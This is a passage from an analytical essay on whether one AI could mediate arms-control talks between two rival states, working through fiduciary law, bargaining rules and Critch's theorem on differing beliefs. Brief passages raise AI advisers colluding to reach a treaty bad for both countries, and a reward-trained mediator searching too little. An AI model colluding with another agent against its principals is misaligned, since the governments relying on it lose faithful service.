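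Andrew Tuch replied in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021) that company law doesn't force this choice. Directors may pursue profit only within the law, so if the law imposed duties to users, the company would have to meet them first. Asset managers, for example, already owe fiduciary duties to clients while having their own shareholders. Tuch's legal argument seems stronger, but Khan and Pozen have a strong practical point. A company that profits from breaking a duty will be tempted to break it, especially if its users can't see what it does with their data.

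If A and B hired a commercial developer, a law like this could put both states' interests above its shareholders'. The developer then couldn't sell A's files or retrain the model to please a better-paying customer. But Tuch's solution ranks the company's duties, and it doesn't rank the duty to A against the duty to B. Balkin's narrower duty is more helpful, since a developer could promise both states that it will never use their confidences against them.

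Kolt applies agency law directly to AI agents. Principals normally control human agents through incentives, monitoring and the threat of legal action, but Kolt argues that these may fail with AI agents that make decisions people can't interpret, at great speed and scale. His central question is whether such agents can reliably, safely and ethically pursue the goals set for them. Two opposed states would face this problem and would also have to set the goals.

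### Would two separate AIs do better?

When one lawyer can't serve both sides, the usual legal remedy is for each side to hire its own. A and B could likewise use separate AI advisers. Each adviser could then owe its government undivided loyalty, and the launcher problem would disappear because A's adviser would never have been given B's secret.

Another argument for using opposed advocates is that they find out more. In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole model a decision-maker who can favour one side, favour the other or leave things as they are. Searching for evidence for each side costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*. If evidence turns up for both sides, it cancels out and the decision-maker leaves things as they are. The decision-maker can't observe how hard anyone searches, so rewards can depend only on the final decision.

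Suppose a single neutral investigator receives *w* whenever the evidence changes the decision. Searching one side earns her *xw* on average. If she searches both, exactly one search succeeds with probability 2*x*(1 − *x*), so the second search adds only

2*x*(1 − *x*)*w* − *xw* = *x*(1 − 2*x*)*w*

to her expected reward. The addition is small because the second search may cancel out the first. If *K* is 1 and *x* is 0.4, she needs a reward of 12.5 to search both sides, and her expected pay is 6 for work that costs her 2. If *x* is 0.5 or more, no reward of this kind will persuade her to do both.

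Now suppose there are two advocates, each of whom receives a reward only if the decision goes her way. Each wins with probability *x*(1 − *x*), so a reward of about 4.2 is enough. Their combined expected pay is 2, which just covers the cost of their work.

This argument is weaker for AI than for people. An AI doesn't need payment, and both states could inspect a log of its searches. Still, a developer might train a shared mediator by rewarding it whenever its findings changed the course of the talks. That mediator would have the same reason as the neutral investigator to stop after one search. It would be better to reward the mediator for searching thoroughly, if the developer can measure that.

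Separate AIs also have to work together. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood study this in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024), where each principal sends its own agent to act for it. They measure how far the principals' combined welfare falls short of the best possible outcome, and prove an upper limit on that loss. Leaving aside irrational play by individual agents, it has roughly this form:

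loss to the principals ≤ agents' failure to cooperate + misalignment + miscalibration

*Misalignment* is the gap between what each agent wants and what its own principal wants. *Miscalibration* arises when the agents' cooperation gives the principals different weights from those used to judge the outcome. To guarantee a good result, all three terms have to be small.

For example, suppose a frank exchange of offers is worth 10 to A and B together, a cautious exchange is worth 2, and a frank offer met by a cautious one is worth 1. Even if each AI is perfectly aligned with its government, and both governments care only about the total, each AI will stay cautious if it expects the other to. The states then get 2 instead of 10, although their interests don't conflict. A single AI handling the whole exchange could avoid this, but its designers would have to choose how much weight to give each state's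 interests, which two separate AIs would settle by bargaining.

Using two copies of the same model wouldn't fully separate the advisers. American rules generally treat the lawyers in one firm as a single lawyer for conflicts of interest, and two copies have the same developer and probably the same blind spots. Two different models could still fail the states they advise together. Kolt warns that AI agents acting for competing sellers may learn to collude at consumers' expense, and two advisers might likewise settle on a treaty that was easy to agree on but bad for both countries.

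Critch's larger worry is that states with separate AIs will race to build more powerful ones. This is a good reason to want a shared system, but a shared mediator alone wouldn't prevent a race. Governments already use AI to prepare their own positions, and having a mediator is unlikely to make them stop. The danger also seems much greater with systems that direct weapons or research than with ones that advise a delegation.

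A and B could therefore each keep their own adviser, which would owe its government every fiduciary duty, and also share an AI that treats neither state as a client. A state with a much weaker adviser would be at a disadvantage, as a poor defendant is against a rich company's lawyers. The shared AI could reduce that disadvantage by giving both delegations the same analysis of every draft.

### The duties that survive

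Even without clients, the shared AI would owe something to both states. Most of the prohibitions survive, while most of the duties to act for one side do not:

| Duty | To a single client | To two opposed states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty | Use everything it knows for the client | Never use what one state confided against that state |
| Confidentiality | Keep the client's secrets from everyone | Keep the kinds of secrets that both states agreed it could keep |
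| Candour | Volunteer everything relevant | Never mislead either state, and tell both what kinds of facts it withholds |
| Care | Work competently and diligently | The same, with equal effort for each state |

Under these duties, the AI could handle A's question about the twenty launchers by never advising either state on whether to accept a trade. It would have to follow this rule from the first day, so that its refusal revealed nothing. A would ask its own adviser, which might get the answer wrong, but A would have known that risk when it agreed to the arrangement.

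Secrets are harder to protect when the AI drafts proposals, because an AI that knows about the failing engines might value those launchers differently even if it never mentions them. The states could keep such secrets out of the part of the system that drafts, but its proposals would then be less well informed. Even a mediator that fulfilled all these duties would have no reason to propose one of the four missile packages over another.

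## If the AI pursues joint gains, which agreement should it choose?

An AI built to pursue joint gains would have a reason to prefer some treaties to others, but the instruction to "maximise joint gains" doesn't settle which one it should choose. Economists have worked out several rules for carrying it out, and the four best-known lead to four different outcomes when applied to the four missile packages.

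### The bargaining problem

*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash 1950) gave the standard description of this situation and included trade between two nations among its examples. A *bargaining problem* consists of the payoffs that the two parties could reach by agreeing, together with the disagreement point. An agreement needs both parties' consent, so either can bring about disagreement alone. A *bargaining solution* is a rule that picks one agreement for every such problem. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that such a rule can be read as a prediction of what bargainers will do or as advice from an arbitrator; the second reading is the one that matters for a shared AI.

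The payoffs are *utilities*, numbers that represent how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another. Nash derived them from choices between gambles. Suppose that for state A no treaty counts as 0 and its favourite package, X, counts as 12. If A would just as soon have package Y for certain as take a gamble with a 7 in 12 chance of X and otherwise no treaty, then Y is worth 7 to A. The payoffs below are invented for illustration:

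| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B | Sum | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W: low ceiling, scheduled visits | 1 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| X: high ceiling, short-notice visits | 12 | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Y: low ceiling, short-notice visits | 7 | 5 | 12 | 35 |
| Z: middle ceiling, mixed visits | 5.5 | 5.5 | 11 | 30.25 |
| No treaty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The states may also agree on a lottery. A fair coin toss between X and Y is worth 9.5 to A and 3 to B, the average of each state's values for the two packages. Governments are unlikely to decide on missiles by coin toss, but if they value every year equally, they could get much the same result by applying X for half the life of the treaty and Y for the other half.

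An agreement is *Pareto optimal* if no alternative is better for one party without being worse for the other. All four packages are Pareto optimal, even when the alternatives include lotteries, so the AI needs another rule to choose among them.

### Four rules, four outcomes

Write *a* and *b* for what an agreement is worth to A and B, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ for what they get without one. The *utilitarian* rule picks the agreement with the largest sum:

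maximise *a* + *b*

An AI that adds up the two states' utilities chooses X, with a total of 13, although B gets only 1. The main support for adding up utilities is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) applies it to an agent with several principals. If the principals agree about the probabilities, a Pareto optimal policy is one that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities.

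The theorem doesn't specify the weights, and the best package here depends on them. If B's utility counts for less than 1.25 times A's, the best package is X. Between 1.25 and 3 it is Y, between 3 and 4.5 it is Z, and above 4.5 it is W. This fits Critch's proof that, for agents that can randomise between policies, every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. Harsanyi argued for equal weights on the grounds that someone with an even chance of ending up in either party's position would want the highest average utility, but A and B already know which state they are.

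Nash's own rule multiplies the two gains over the disagreement point:

maximise (*a* − *a*₀)(*b* − *b*₀)

A product is small if either factor is small, so X scores only 12 and the rule picks Y, with 35. Nash started from conditions, or *axioms*, that a reasonable solution should meet, and proved that only this rule meets all of them. The outcome should be Pareto optimal. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both should gain equally (*symmetry*). Changing the units of either party's utility should not change the agreement (*scale invariance*). And removing agreements the parties wouldn't have chosen should not change their choice (*contraction independence*).

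The missile packages show how the proof works. Scale invariance lets us divide all of A's payoffs by 7 and all of B's by 5. Y is then worth 1 to each state, and no other package exceeds its total of 2 (X comes closest, with 1.91). Suppose the states could instead reach any division with a total of up to 2. This larger problem is the same for both states, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require the AI to choose the division that gives each state 1. That division is Y, which is also available in the original problem, so contraction independence requires the AI to choose Y there too.

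The last axiom is the controversial one. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept the first three and replaced it. Their rule looks at the most each state could get from any agreement that the other would accept, which here is *a*ₘ = 12 for A and *b*ₘ = 6.5 for B. It then gives both states the same fraction of their best possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible:

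(*a* − *a*₀)/(*a*ₘ − *a*₀) = (*b* − *b*₀)/(*b*ₘ − *b*₀)

With the missile packages, the result is a lottery with an 82% chance of Y and an 18% chance of X. It is worth about 7.9 to A and 4.3 to B, or 66% of each state's maximum.

The replacement axiom, *individual monotonicity*, requires that new options not hurt a party if they leave the other party's best possible payoff unchanged. Nash's rule violates this. Suppose a new tamper-proof sensor makes possible a fifth package worth 6 to A and 6.4 to B. Neither state's best possible payoff changes, but the best agreement under Nash's rule is now a lottery worth about 6.6 to A, which would have got 7 without the sensor. A would therefore have a reason to oppose better verification technology. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, both states would gain from the sensor.

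Their rule has a different weakness. If the delegations remove W from the list, B's best possible payoff falls from 6.5 to 5.5, and the recommended lottery shifts so that B gets only 3.9. B loses by giving up a package that A was never likely to sign, so each state would want to keep its own most extreme demands on the list.

The *egalitarian* rule, which Kalai (1977) set out in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, makes the two gains equal and as large as possible:

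*a* − *a*₀ = *b* − *b*₀

The egalitarian rule picks Z, where both states gain 5.5, so neither government would have to defend a treaty from which its rival gained more. Kıbrıs gives the rule's axioms as a slightly weaker form of Pareto optimality, symmetry, indifference to where each party's scale starts, and *strong monotonicity*, which means that no party loses when more agreements become possible. The rule is not scale invariant, so changing the units in which one state's gains are measured can change which agreement it picks.

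A gets 12 from the utilitarian rule, 7.9 from Kalai and Smorodinsky's, 7 from Nash's and 5.5 from the egalitarian one. The order is reversed for B. If the two governments know these payoffs when they choose the AI's rule, they will argue about the rule just as they argued about the treaty.

There is some reason to expect that argument to end at Nash's rule. Kıbrıs describes a game by Eric van Damme in which each party names a rule. If the two rules disagree, neither party may get more than it claimed under its own rule, and they apply both rules again to the packages that remain. For a large class of rules, the only equilibrium is for both parties to name Nash's. If A names Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule and B names Nash's, A's claim falls from 7.9 to 7.4, then to 7.2, and eventually to 7, which is what A gets from Y. But the process doesn't always produce an agreement. If A names Nash's rule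 and B names the egalitarian one, A keeps claiming 7 and B keeps claiming 5.5, and no package provides both.

### Comparing one state's gain with the other's

Suppose B reports its payoffs on a scale twice as large, so that W is worth 13 to it, X is worth 2, Y is worth 10 and Z is worth 11. B would still make the same choices. Y now has the largest sum, 17, so the utilitarian rule switches from X to Y. The egalitarian rule switches from Z to a lottery between Y and X, which is worth about 8.2 to A and 4.1 to B in B's original units. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules each select the same agreement as before.

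The new scale helps B under the utilitarian rule, because B's gains look more important, and hurts it under the egalitarian rule, because B seems to be getting too much. This also gives B a reason to misreport its scale. Serrano (2004) notes in *Fifty Years of the Nash Program, 1953-2003* that any procedure designed to produce the egalitarian outcome therefore has to change when the utility scales change.

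The scale is hard to determine because neither government's choices can reveal whether a point for A is as important as a point for B. A's choices between gambles show only that Y is worth 7/12 as much to A as X, and B's choices show only how B ranks its own options. Asking the governments wouldn't help, since each would say that its own security mattered more.

Designers could choose a common scale themselves, for example by counting each state's best package as 1 and no treaty as 0. Y would then have the largest sum, and the egalitarian rule would become Kalai and Smorodinsky's. But this scale assumes that a country of ten million has as much at stake as a country of a billion. Counting expected deaths would avoid that assumption but leave out sovereignty, which may be B's main concern when it closes its sites to inspectors.

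Money makes the comparison easier. Nash showed that if both parties value money in roughly the same way and can pay each other, they should choose the deal with the largest total profit and split it equally. If the missile payoffs were in billions of dollars, A and B would sign X and A would pay B 5.5 billion, leaving each with 6.5. The other rules would accept that deal too. States sometimes pay for disarmament. Under a 1993 agreement, the United States bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads. But a billion dollars means less to a rich state than to a poor one, and some governments would not sell access to their military sites at any price.

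An AI could use Nash's rule or Kalai and Smorodinsky's to avoid comparing how much each state has at stake, but it couldn't then account for a real difference. If short-notice inspections were a nuisance to A but a threat to B's survival, neither rule would give B extra weight for that.

Under both of these rules, a party also does better when its opponent is more averse to risk. In Kıbrıs's main example, the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate over a tariff, which the EU wants low and the candidate wants high. When both are neutral about risk, Nash's rule sets the tariff halfway between the two extremes. When the candidate becomes more averse to risk, Nash's rule lowers the tariff to a third of the range, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's lowers it to 38%. This is quite believable as a description of bargaining, but it is a less attractive target for a mediator, because the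 government more frightened of a breakdown would get the worse treaty.

### When the disagreement point is a threat

Nash's 1950 paper assumes that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Two states with missiles don't meet this condition. What each gets without a treaty depends on what the other does, and either can try to change that outcome before the AI recommends an agreement.

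Suppose A starts an arms build-up that would make a world without a treaty worth 4 to it instead of 0. To keep the example simple, suppose that B's payoff without a treaty stays at 0 and that the four packages are worth the same as before. Nash's rule now favours a lottery between Y and X. If *t* is the chance of X, A's gain is 3 + 5*t* and B's is 5 − 4*t*, so the AI maximises

(3 + 5*t*)(5 − 4*t*) = 15 + 13*t* − 20*t*²

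The maximum is at *t* = 0.325. The outcome moves from (7, 5) to about (8.6, 3.7), so A gains 1.6 and B loses 1.3, even though the AI has followed its target throughout.

A doesn't even need a build-up that benefits it. If A could credibly threaten that, should the talks fail, it would do something that lowers its own utility by 1 and B's by 4, Nash's rule would recommend the same lottery. An AI that followed this rule would reward A for threatening to hurt both countries, as long as the threatened action would hurt B sufficiently more.

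Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to cover threats. In his model, each party first commits to what it will do if they fail to agree, and these commitments determine the disagreement point. Each party chooses its threat to improve its own terms in the final deal. Because better terms for one party are worse for the other, the choice of threats is a purely competitive game, even though the parties then cooperate. If they reach a deal, its terms reflect the threats even though neither party carries them out.

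This model explains how threats affect bargaining between parties who can bind themselves, but it doesn't show that a mediator should reward threats. Nash noted, in a passage that Serrano quotes, that the theory needs "a sort of umpire" to hold the players to their threats and bargains. Two rival states have no such umpire, and a shared AI wouldn't help them by becoming one. It could refuse to count any threat that a government would probably not carry out, such as one that would lower its own payoff by 1 and bring no benefit. That would help only to a limited extent, because Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when two parties with contracts deal with each other repeatedly, as neighbouring states do.

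Some bargaining rules reward threats more than others. The table shows what A gains from its build-up under each rule. It includes *equal sacrifice*, a rule under which both states fall short of their best possible payoff by the same amount.

| Rule | Payoffs before the build-up | Payoffs after | A's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian | (12, 1) | (12, 1) | 0 |
| Equal sacrifice | (8.9, 3.4) | (9.3, 3.1) | 0.4 |
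| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (7.9, 4.3) | (8.8, 3.5) | 0.9 |
| Nash | (7, 5) | (8.6, 3.7) | 1.6 |
| Egalitarian | (5.5, 5.5) | (8.1, 4.1) | 2.6 |

The egalitarian rule rewards the build-up most. It gives each state its disagreement payoff and then splits the rest equally, so a higher disagreement payoff counts in full.

Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, studied how much two parties would spend on weapons if they knew in advance which rule would settle their dispute. In the model, both claim the same territory, and each divides its workforce between producing goods and making guns, which improve its chances in a war. They then divide the land by the rule. If the two are identical, each gets half the land under every rule, so the labor spent on guns is wasted. The parties arm most under the egalitarian rule, less under Kalai and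 Smorodinsky's, and least under equal sacrifice, so equal sacrifice leaves both better off than the other two rules do. In numerical tests, that ranking failed only when the parties differed substantially.

A later paper, *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, adds trade to the model and finds that Nash's rule always leads to some arming. When the gains from trade are large, at least one of the other rules can support peace with no arming.

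In these models, the parties know the rule and trust that it will apply. Two governments that share an AI with a published target would be nearly in that position, perhaps more so than governments with a human mediator, whose judgement they can only guess at. The effect on military budgets could therefore be a reason to reject a rule that otherwise looks fair. Equal sacrifice is a difficult alternative, though, because it also requires a common scale for the two states' utilities. Threats don't affect the utilitarian rule only because it doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so it can lead to a treaty that is worse for one state than having none. If B could get 2 without a treaty, the rule would still select X, which gives B 1.

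A better reply may be to fix the baseline at an agreed date. The AI would measure both states' gains from the forces they had on, say, 1 January of the previous year, so later build-ups would not count. With A's baseline held at 0, Nash's rule would again select Y. The date should already have passed when the states announce it, because a future date would start a race to arm before it arrived.

A baseline set at a past date can also be unfair. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 measured most industrial countries' emissions cuts from their 1990 levels. Russia's emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy by then, so Russia received a large surplus of allowances without having to cut emissions. In missile talks, a fixed date would favour a state that had finished its build-up just before that date. It would also ignore harmless improvements made since then, such as a new radar that makes A safer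 without threatening B.

A fixed baseline also can't stop a state from leaving the talks. If A's build-up made having no treaty worth 9 to it, the AI would still recommend Y, which is worth 7 to A, and A would refuse. The AI would then have to offer A at least 9 or accept that the talks had failed. Fixing the date therefore removes the reward for small and medium threats, but a large enough threat still works. Only a limit on arming during the talks would solve that problem.

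### Does a state have a utility function?

All these rules take two numbers for each treaty as given. Nash's derivation of those numbers assumes that a party can compare any two outcomes, and that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z. A person may roughly meet these conditions, but a government need not, even if each of its ministers does. Suppose that A's defence ministry ranks three treaties X, Y, Z, its foreign ministry ranks them Y, Z, X, and its finance ministry ranks them Z, X, Y. If any two ministries can outvote the third, A prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. No utility function represents those preferences, and if the AI compared the treaties two at a time, keeping the preferred one each time, the final choice would depend on which pair it asked about first.

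The governments could more easily provide rankings alone, but the AI could do much less with them. Kıbrıs reports a theorem by Lloyd Shapley that applies when two parties have an unlimited range of possible agreements. Any rule based only on the parties' rankings must either always give the same party everything or always recommend disagreement. More rules are available for a short list like the four packages, but A ranks these X, Y, Z, W and B ranks them in reverse order, so the rankings provide no reason to prefer Y to Z.

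The AI could instead ask each government for an official brief that scores every package and the absence of a treaty. The scores would be an instruction that a cabinet could debate and sign, much as it signs a negotiating mandate today, so they wouldn't have to describe what the state "really" wants. Whether the scores were honest would be a separate problem. With these briefs and a baseline fixed in the past, Nash's rule seems the best default for A and B, since the AI wouldn't need to decide whose points are worth more. Both governments should accept the rule before they fill in the scores, while neither can be sure which treaty it will produce.

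A state may also value its rival's losses. Suppose A and B each subtract half of the other's payoff from its own. W is then worth −2.25 to A, and X is worth −5 to B, so only Y and Z are still better than no treaty for both states. If each subtracted all of the other's payoff, one state's gain would always be the other's loss, and there would be no joint gains. Harsanyi thought that malicious preferences should not count when adding up utilities. Between armed rivals, however, malice is hard to tell from caution, because A may want B to be weaker only to be safe. The AI could use the payoffs that include the rivalry to work out which treaties both states would sign, then rank those treaties by the payoffs that leave it out. In this example it would drop W and X, and Nash's rule would choose Y over Z.

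A signed brief also doesn't settle whose interests its scores represent. A government that expects to lose an election might give a high score to any treaty it can announce before the vote, even though the treaty would bind its successor for fifteen years. A ruler who fears a coup more than a war might score inspections by how much they would reveal to his own generals. People who live beside the launch sites could have different priorities from either. An AI that served the states' joint gains would serve the preferences of whoever filled in the brief, and it could reach an agreement that was Pareto optimal for the two governments but made both populations worse off.

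## What if the two states disagree about the facts?

In the missile example, A and B agreed about what each treaty would lead to, but real governments often don't. A may expect short-notice inspections to turn up hidden launchers, while B expects the inspectors to find nothing. Harsanyi's theorem, which supports a fixed weighted sum of the two states' utilities, applies only if both states assign the same probabilities. Critch worked out what has to replace that sum when the probabilities differ.

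### Critch's theorem

In Critch's model, two players choose a *policy* for a machine, meaning a complete plan for what it will do after any possible series of observations. Each player has its own utility function and its own beliefs about what the machine will observe, and judges every policy by those beliefs. Whether a policy is Pareto optimal therefore depends on how each player judges it before the machine observes anything. Critch also assumes that each player knows exactly what the other believes and still disagrees.

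Call A player 1 and B player 2. *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights that they agree on at the start. *P*₁(*o*) is the probability that A's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far, given its own actions. *E*₁[*U*₁] is the utility that A, by its own beliefs, expects from the machine's next action. Critch proved that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, it always chooses the action that solves this problem:

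maximise *w*₁*P*₁(*o*)*E*₁[*U*₁] + *w*₂*P*₂(*o*)*E*₂[*U*₂]

The AI has to estimate each state's benefit using that state's own beliefs, even if it has good reason to think them wrong. It also has to give more weight over time to whichever state better predicted what the AI observed.

A Pareto optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of the payoffs the two players expect before the machine starts. Each player's expectation is an average over everything the machine might observe, weighted by how likely that player thinks each observation is. If A thinks an observation likely and B thinks it unlikely, both expect to do better under a plan that favours A if the machine observes it and B if it doesn't.

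The same arithmetic would describe a machine trying to find out which player's goals were morally correct and treating accurate predictions as evidence. Critch calls this link between accuracy and moral correctness a fiction. It would be a bad basis for diplomacy, because a government with better satellites may predict inspections more accurately without having a stronger claim to a disputed border.

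### A bet over a cake

Critch illustrates the theorem with Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. Neither cares about the colour.

The robot could split the cake equally, which is worth 20 to each. It could also give the whole cake to Alice if it looks red and to Bob if it looks green. Alice then expects

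0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27

and Bob, who expects green, also gets 27. Both prefer the bet.

Suppose the weights start at 50:50 and the cake looks red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 90:10. Alice then gets the whole cake, because that scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20 and giving it all to Bob scores 3.

No fixed weights can produce this result. If Alice's weight is always *r*, then whatever the colour, giving her the whole cake scores 30*r*, splitting it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*). The robot therefore gives Alice the whole cake if *r* is above 2/3, gives it to Bob if *r* is below 1/3, and splits it if *r* is between the two. At exactly 1/3, splitting the cake and giving it all to Bob score the same, so the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but Alice would still never get more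 than half. The same is true for Bob at exactly 2/3. Whatever the weight, at least one of them expects 20 or less.

### A treaty that contains a bet

A and B could make a similar bet. Suppose they agree to a year of inspections, followed by package X if the inspectors find undeclared launchers and package W if they don't. A is 90% sure that they will find some, and B is 90% sure that they won't. With the payoffs used earlier, and ignoring the first year, the states expect the following:

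| Treaty | A expects | B expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Y, whatever the inspectors find | 7 | 5 |
| Z, whatever the inspectors find | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| X if they find launchers, W if not | 10.9 | 5.95 |

Both states prefer the bet to either compromise, and an AI that started with equal weights and followed Critch's theorem would choose it. Critch and Russell expect contracts between parties with different beliefs to implicitly settle bets like this.

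Even a mild disagreement can change the weights a lot. If A thinks each inspection has a 60% chance of finding something and B thinks 40%, each inspection that does multiplies A's weight relative to B's by 1.5, and each clean inspection divides it by 1.5. If seven of the first ten inspections find something, A's weight will be about five times B's.

A government that claims to be certain takes a much bigger risk. B will probably insist in public that it has no hidden launchers. If the AI takes this to mean that B assigns zero probability to hidden launchers, the first one inspectors find will reduce B's weight to zero, and no later observation can restore it.

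The bet also gives both states a reason to manipulate what the AI observes. A gets 12 if the inspectors find launchers and 1 if they don't, so A could gain by planting evidence and B by obstructing the visits. In Critch's model, the players may disagree about how reliable the machine's sensors are, but they can't tamper with the sensors.

Another problem with this example is that B presumably knows whether it is hiding launchers. B's willingness to take the bet should make A less suspicious, and the disagreement may disappear before anyone signs. The theorem better fits questions on which neither government has inside knowledge, such as whether a new type of sensor will work in the Arctic.

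### Would the losing state stay?

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small machine of this kind. It moves around a grid with one goal for each of two principals. Principal 1 believes that every move works as intended, while Principal 2 believes that a fifth of the moves take the machine somewhere else.

In a world where moves always worked, the machine first headed for Principal 2's goal, but after eight successful moves it turned towards Principal 1's. Principal 1 had been certain that every move would work, while under Principal 2's beliefs eight successes in a row had a probability of only 17%, so Principal 1's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In a world where moves could slip, the first one did, and Principal 1's weight immediately fell to zero.

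Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal expected to get at each step. In the first world, Principal 2 would have remained hopeful until the machine turned, when the principal's expected reward dropped sharply. They point out that a principal in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation, though their simulated principals had no way to leave.

Arms treaties usually allow a party to withdraw after a few months' notice, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Suppose having no treaty is worth 2 to B. If the inspectors find launchers, B is supposed to accept X, which is worth only 1 to it, so B withdraws. A can foresee this, so it has little reason to accept the bet. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach depends on the principals upholding the contract after its bets have been settled.

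The AI could limit the stakes so that the loser never does worse than it would by leaving. If the inspectors found launchers, X could apply for the first three-quarters of the remaining term and Y after that. This combination is worth 2 to B. Before the inspections, A would expect 9.8 instead of 10.9. That is still much better for A than the 7 it gets from Y, and A could be more confident of receiving it.

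Another precaution is for the AI to avoid steps it can't undo. Suppose it runs a monitoring centre that is worth 1 unit a month to each state. It could permanently convert the centre to serve only one state, making it worth 2 units a month to that state and nothing to the other. If A's weight is 60%, sharing the centre scores 1 and converting it for A scores 1.2, so an AI that maximises the weighted sum converts it. Unless the weights are exactly 50:50, the AI converts the centre for whichever state has more weight.

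A year later, B may have satellite images that A badly wants and offer them in exchange for the centre's help. The AI can no longer help B, so A doesn't get the images. If the AI had also counted its future ability to serve each state, it would probably have kept the centre shared. This would make renegotiation easier and give a state whose weight had fallen some reason to stay.

Keeping options open has a drawback in arms control, where a treaty is often valuable because it is hard to reverse. A would much rather see B cut up its launchers than store them, and an AI that gave too much weight to reversibility would recommend storage. The AI's ability to serve both states also isn't enough if they can no longer give it new joint instructions.

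### What Critch leaves open

Critch lists six unsolved problems, roughly from the easiest to the hardest. The first is that Pareto optimality alone protects neither player, since a machine that serves only one of them can be Pareto optimal. The players also have to do better than they would without a deal. The second is that a given pair of weights may allow several policies that divide the benefits differently.

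Third, players who have seen different evidence would want to trade it, and one might give up some weight in return for what the other knows. Critch has no efficient procedure for that trade. Fourth, the machine would have to learn each player's beliefs and goals, because nobody can write them out in full. Fifth, the players might misreport their beliefs and goals. Finally, the model treats the machine as separate from the world it acts on. That assumption is unrealistic if someone can copy or simulate the machine, and it could leave the machine open to extortion.

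For two rival states, the third problem may be the most urgent. Much of their disagreement depends on intelligence each keeps from the other, so the theorem's assumptions will often fail before the AI has observed anything.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Even if all six problems were solved, it isn't obvious that an AI should help two parties to bet against each other. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. At exactly 85%, each expects

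0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1

which is slightly better than staying at home. By Critch's definition, calling off the duel would make both men worse off, so an AI that served them would have to let it go ahead. But one of them is going to die, and at least one of them is badly wrong about his chances.

The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this *spurious unanimity*, where people agree on a choice but have contradictory reasons for it. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives the example of a poor country that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. Some of its people want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life. The others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life unchanged. Mongin argues that an international organisation shouldn't treat their unanimous support as a reason to pay for the bridge.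 Deliberately vague treaties can have the same kind of support, because each side expects the wording to be read its own way.

The cake bet has this problem too. Whatever colour the cake turns out to be, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, while splitting the cake gives them a total of 40. If red and green are in fact equally likely, the bet is worth 15 to each person, less than the 20 each would get from half a cake.

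*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test for such cases, under which an agreement counts as an improvement only if both parties prefer it and there is some single set of beliefs under which both would prefer it. The cake bet fails this test when compared with an equal split, because Alice would need the chance of red to be above 2/3 and Bob would need it to be below 1/3. The missile bet also fails when compared with Y, because it is better for A only if the chance of finding launchers is above 55%, and better for B only if it is below 27%.

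The test doesn't rule out every treaty that depends on what inspectors find. Suppose a treaty lets A deploy extra missiles if inspectors find hidden launchers, in which case A gains 10 and B loses 3. If they find none, A withdraws some missiles, so A loses 2 and B gains 4. If both states think inspectors have a 50% chance of finding launchers, A gains 4 on average and B gains 0.5. This clause works as insurance, because A needs extra missiles most when B is cheating.

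There is a case for letting the states bet anyway. They know that they disagree, and an AI that refused would be putting its judgement ahead of theirs. If it refused, they might choose not to share an AI, which is the outcome Critch most wants to avoid. Gilboa and his colleagues claim only that the two men's agreement to duel gives society no reason to favour the duel, not that it must not take place. But this defence is much more convincing for a bet over a cake than for one over missiles, because governments bet with other people's lives.

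### When both governments expect to win

The duel resembles a common explanation of war between rival states, which political scientists call *mutual optimism*. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) describes two states that must divide $100 or fight for all of it, at a cost of $20 each. If each thinks it has an even chance of winning, war is worth $30 to each, and both would prefer any division that gives each at least $30. If each is certain that it will win, war seems to be worth $80 to each, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. With these costs, no division is acceptable to both once each puts its chance of winning above 70%.

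An AI that followed Critch's theorem would judge each state's interests by that state's own beliefs. If both states were certain of victory and the only alternative was to divide the $100, the AI would choose war. It could avoid this only by finding a cheaper way to settle the bet, such as a joint military exercise to decide who gets the $100. Each state would then expect to receive all of it without paying for a war. But the loser would have to accept the result, and it could easily decide the exercise had been unfair.

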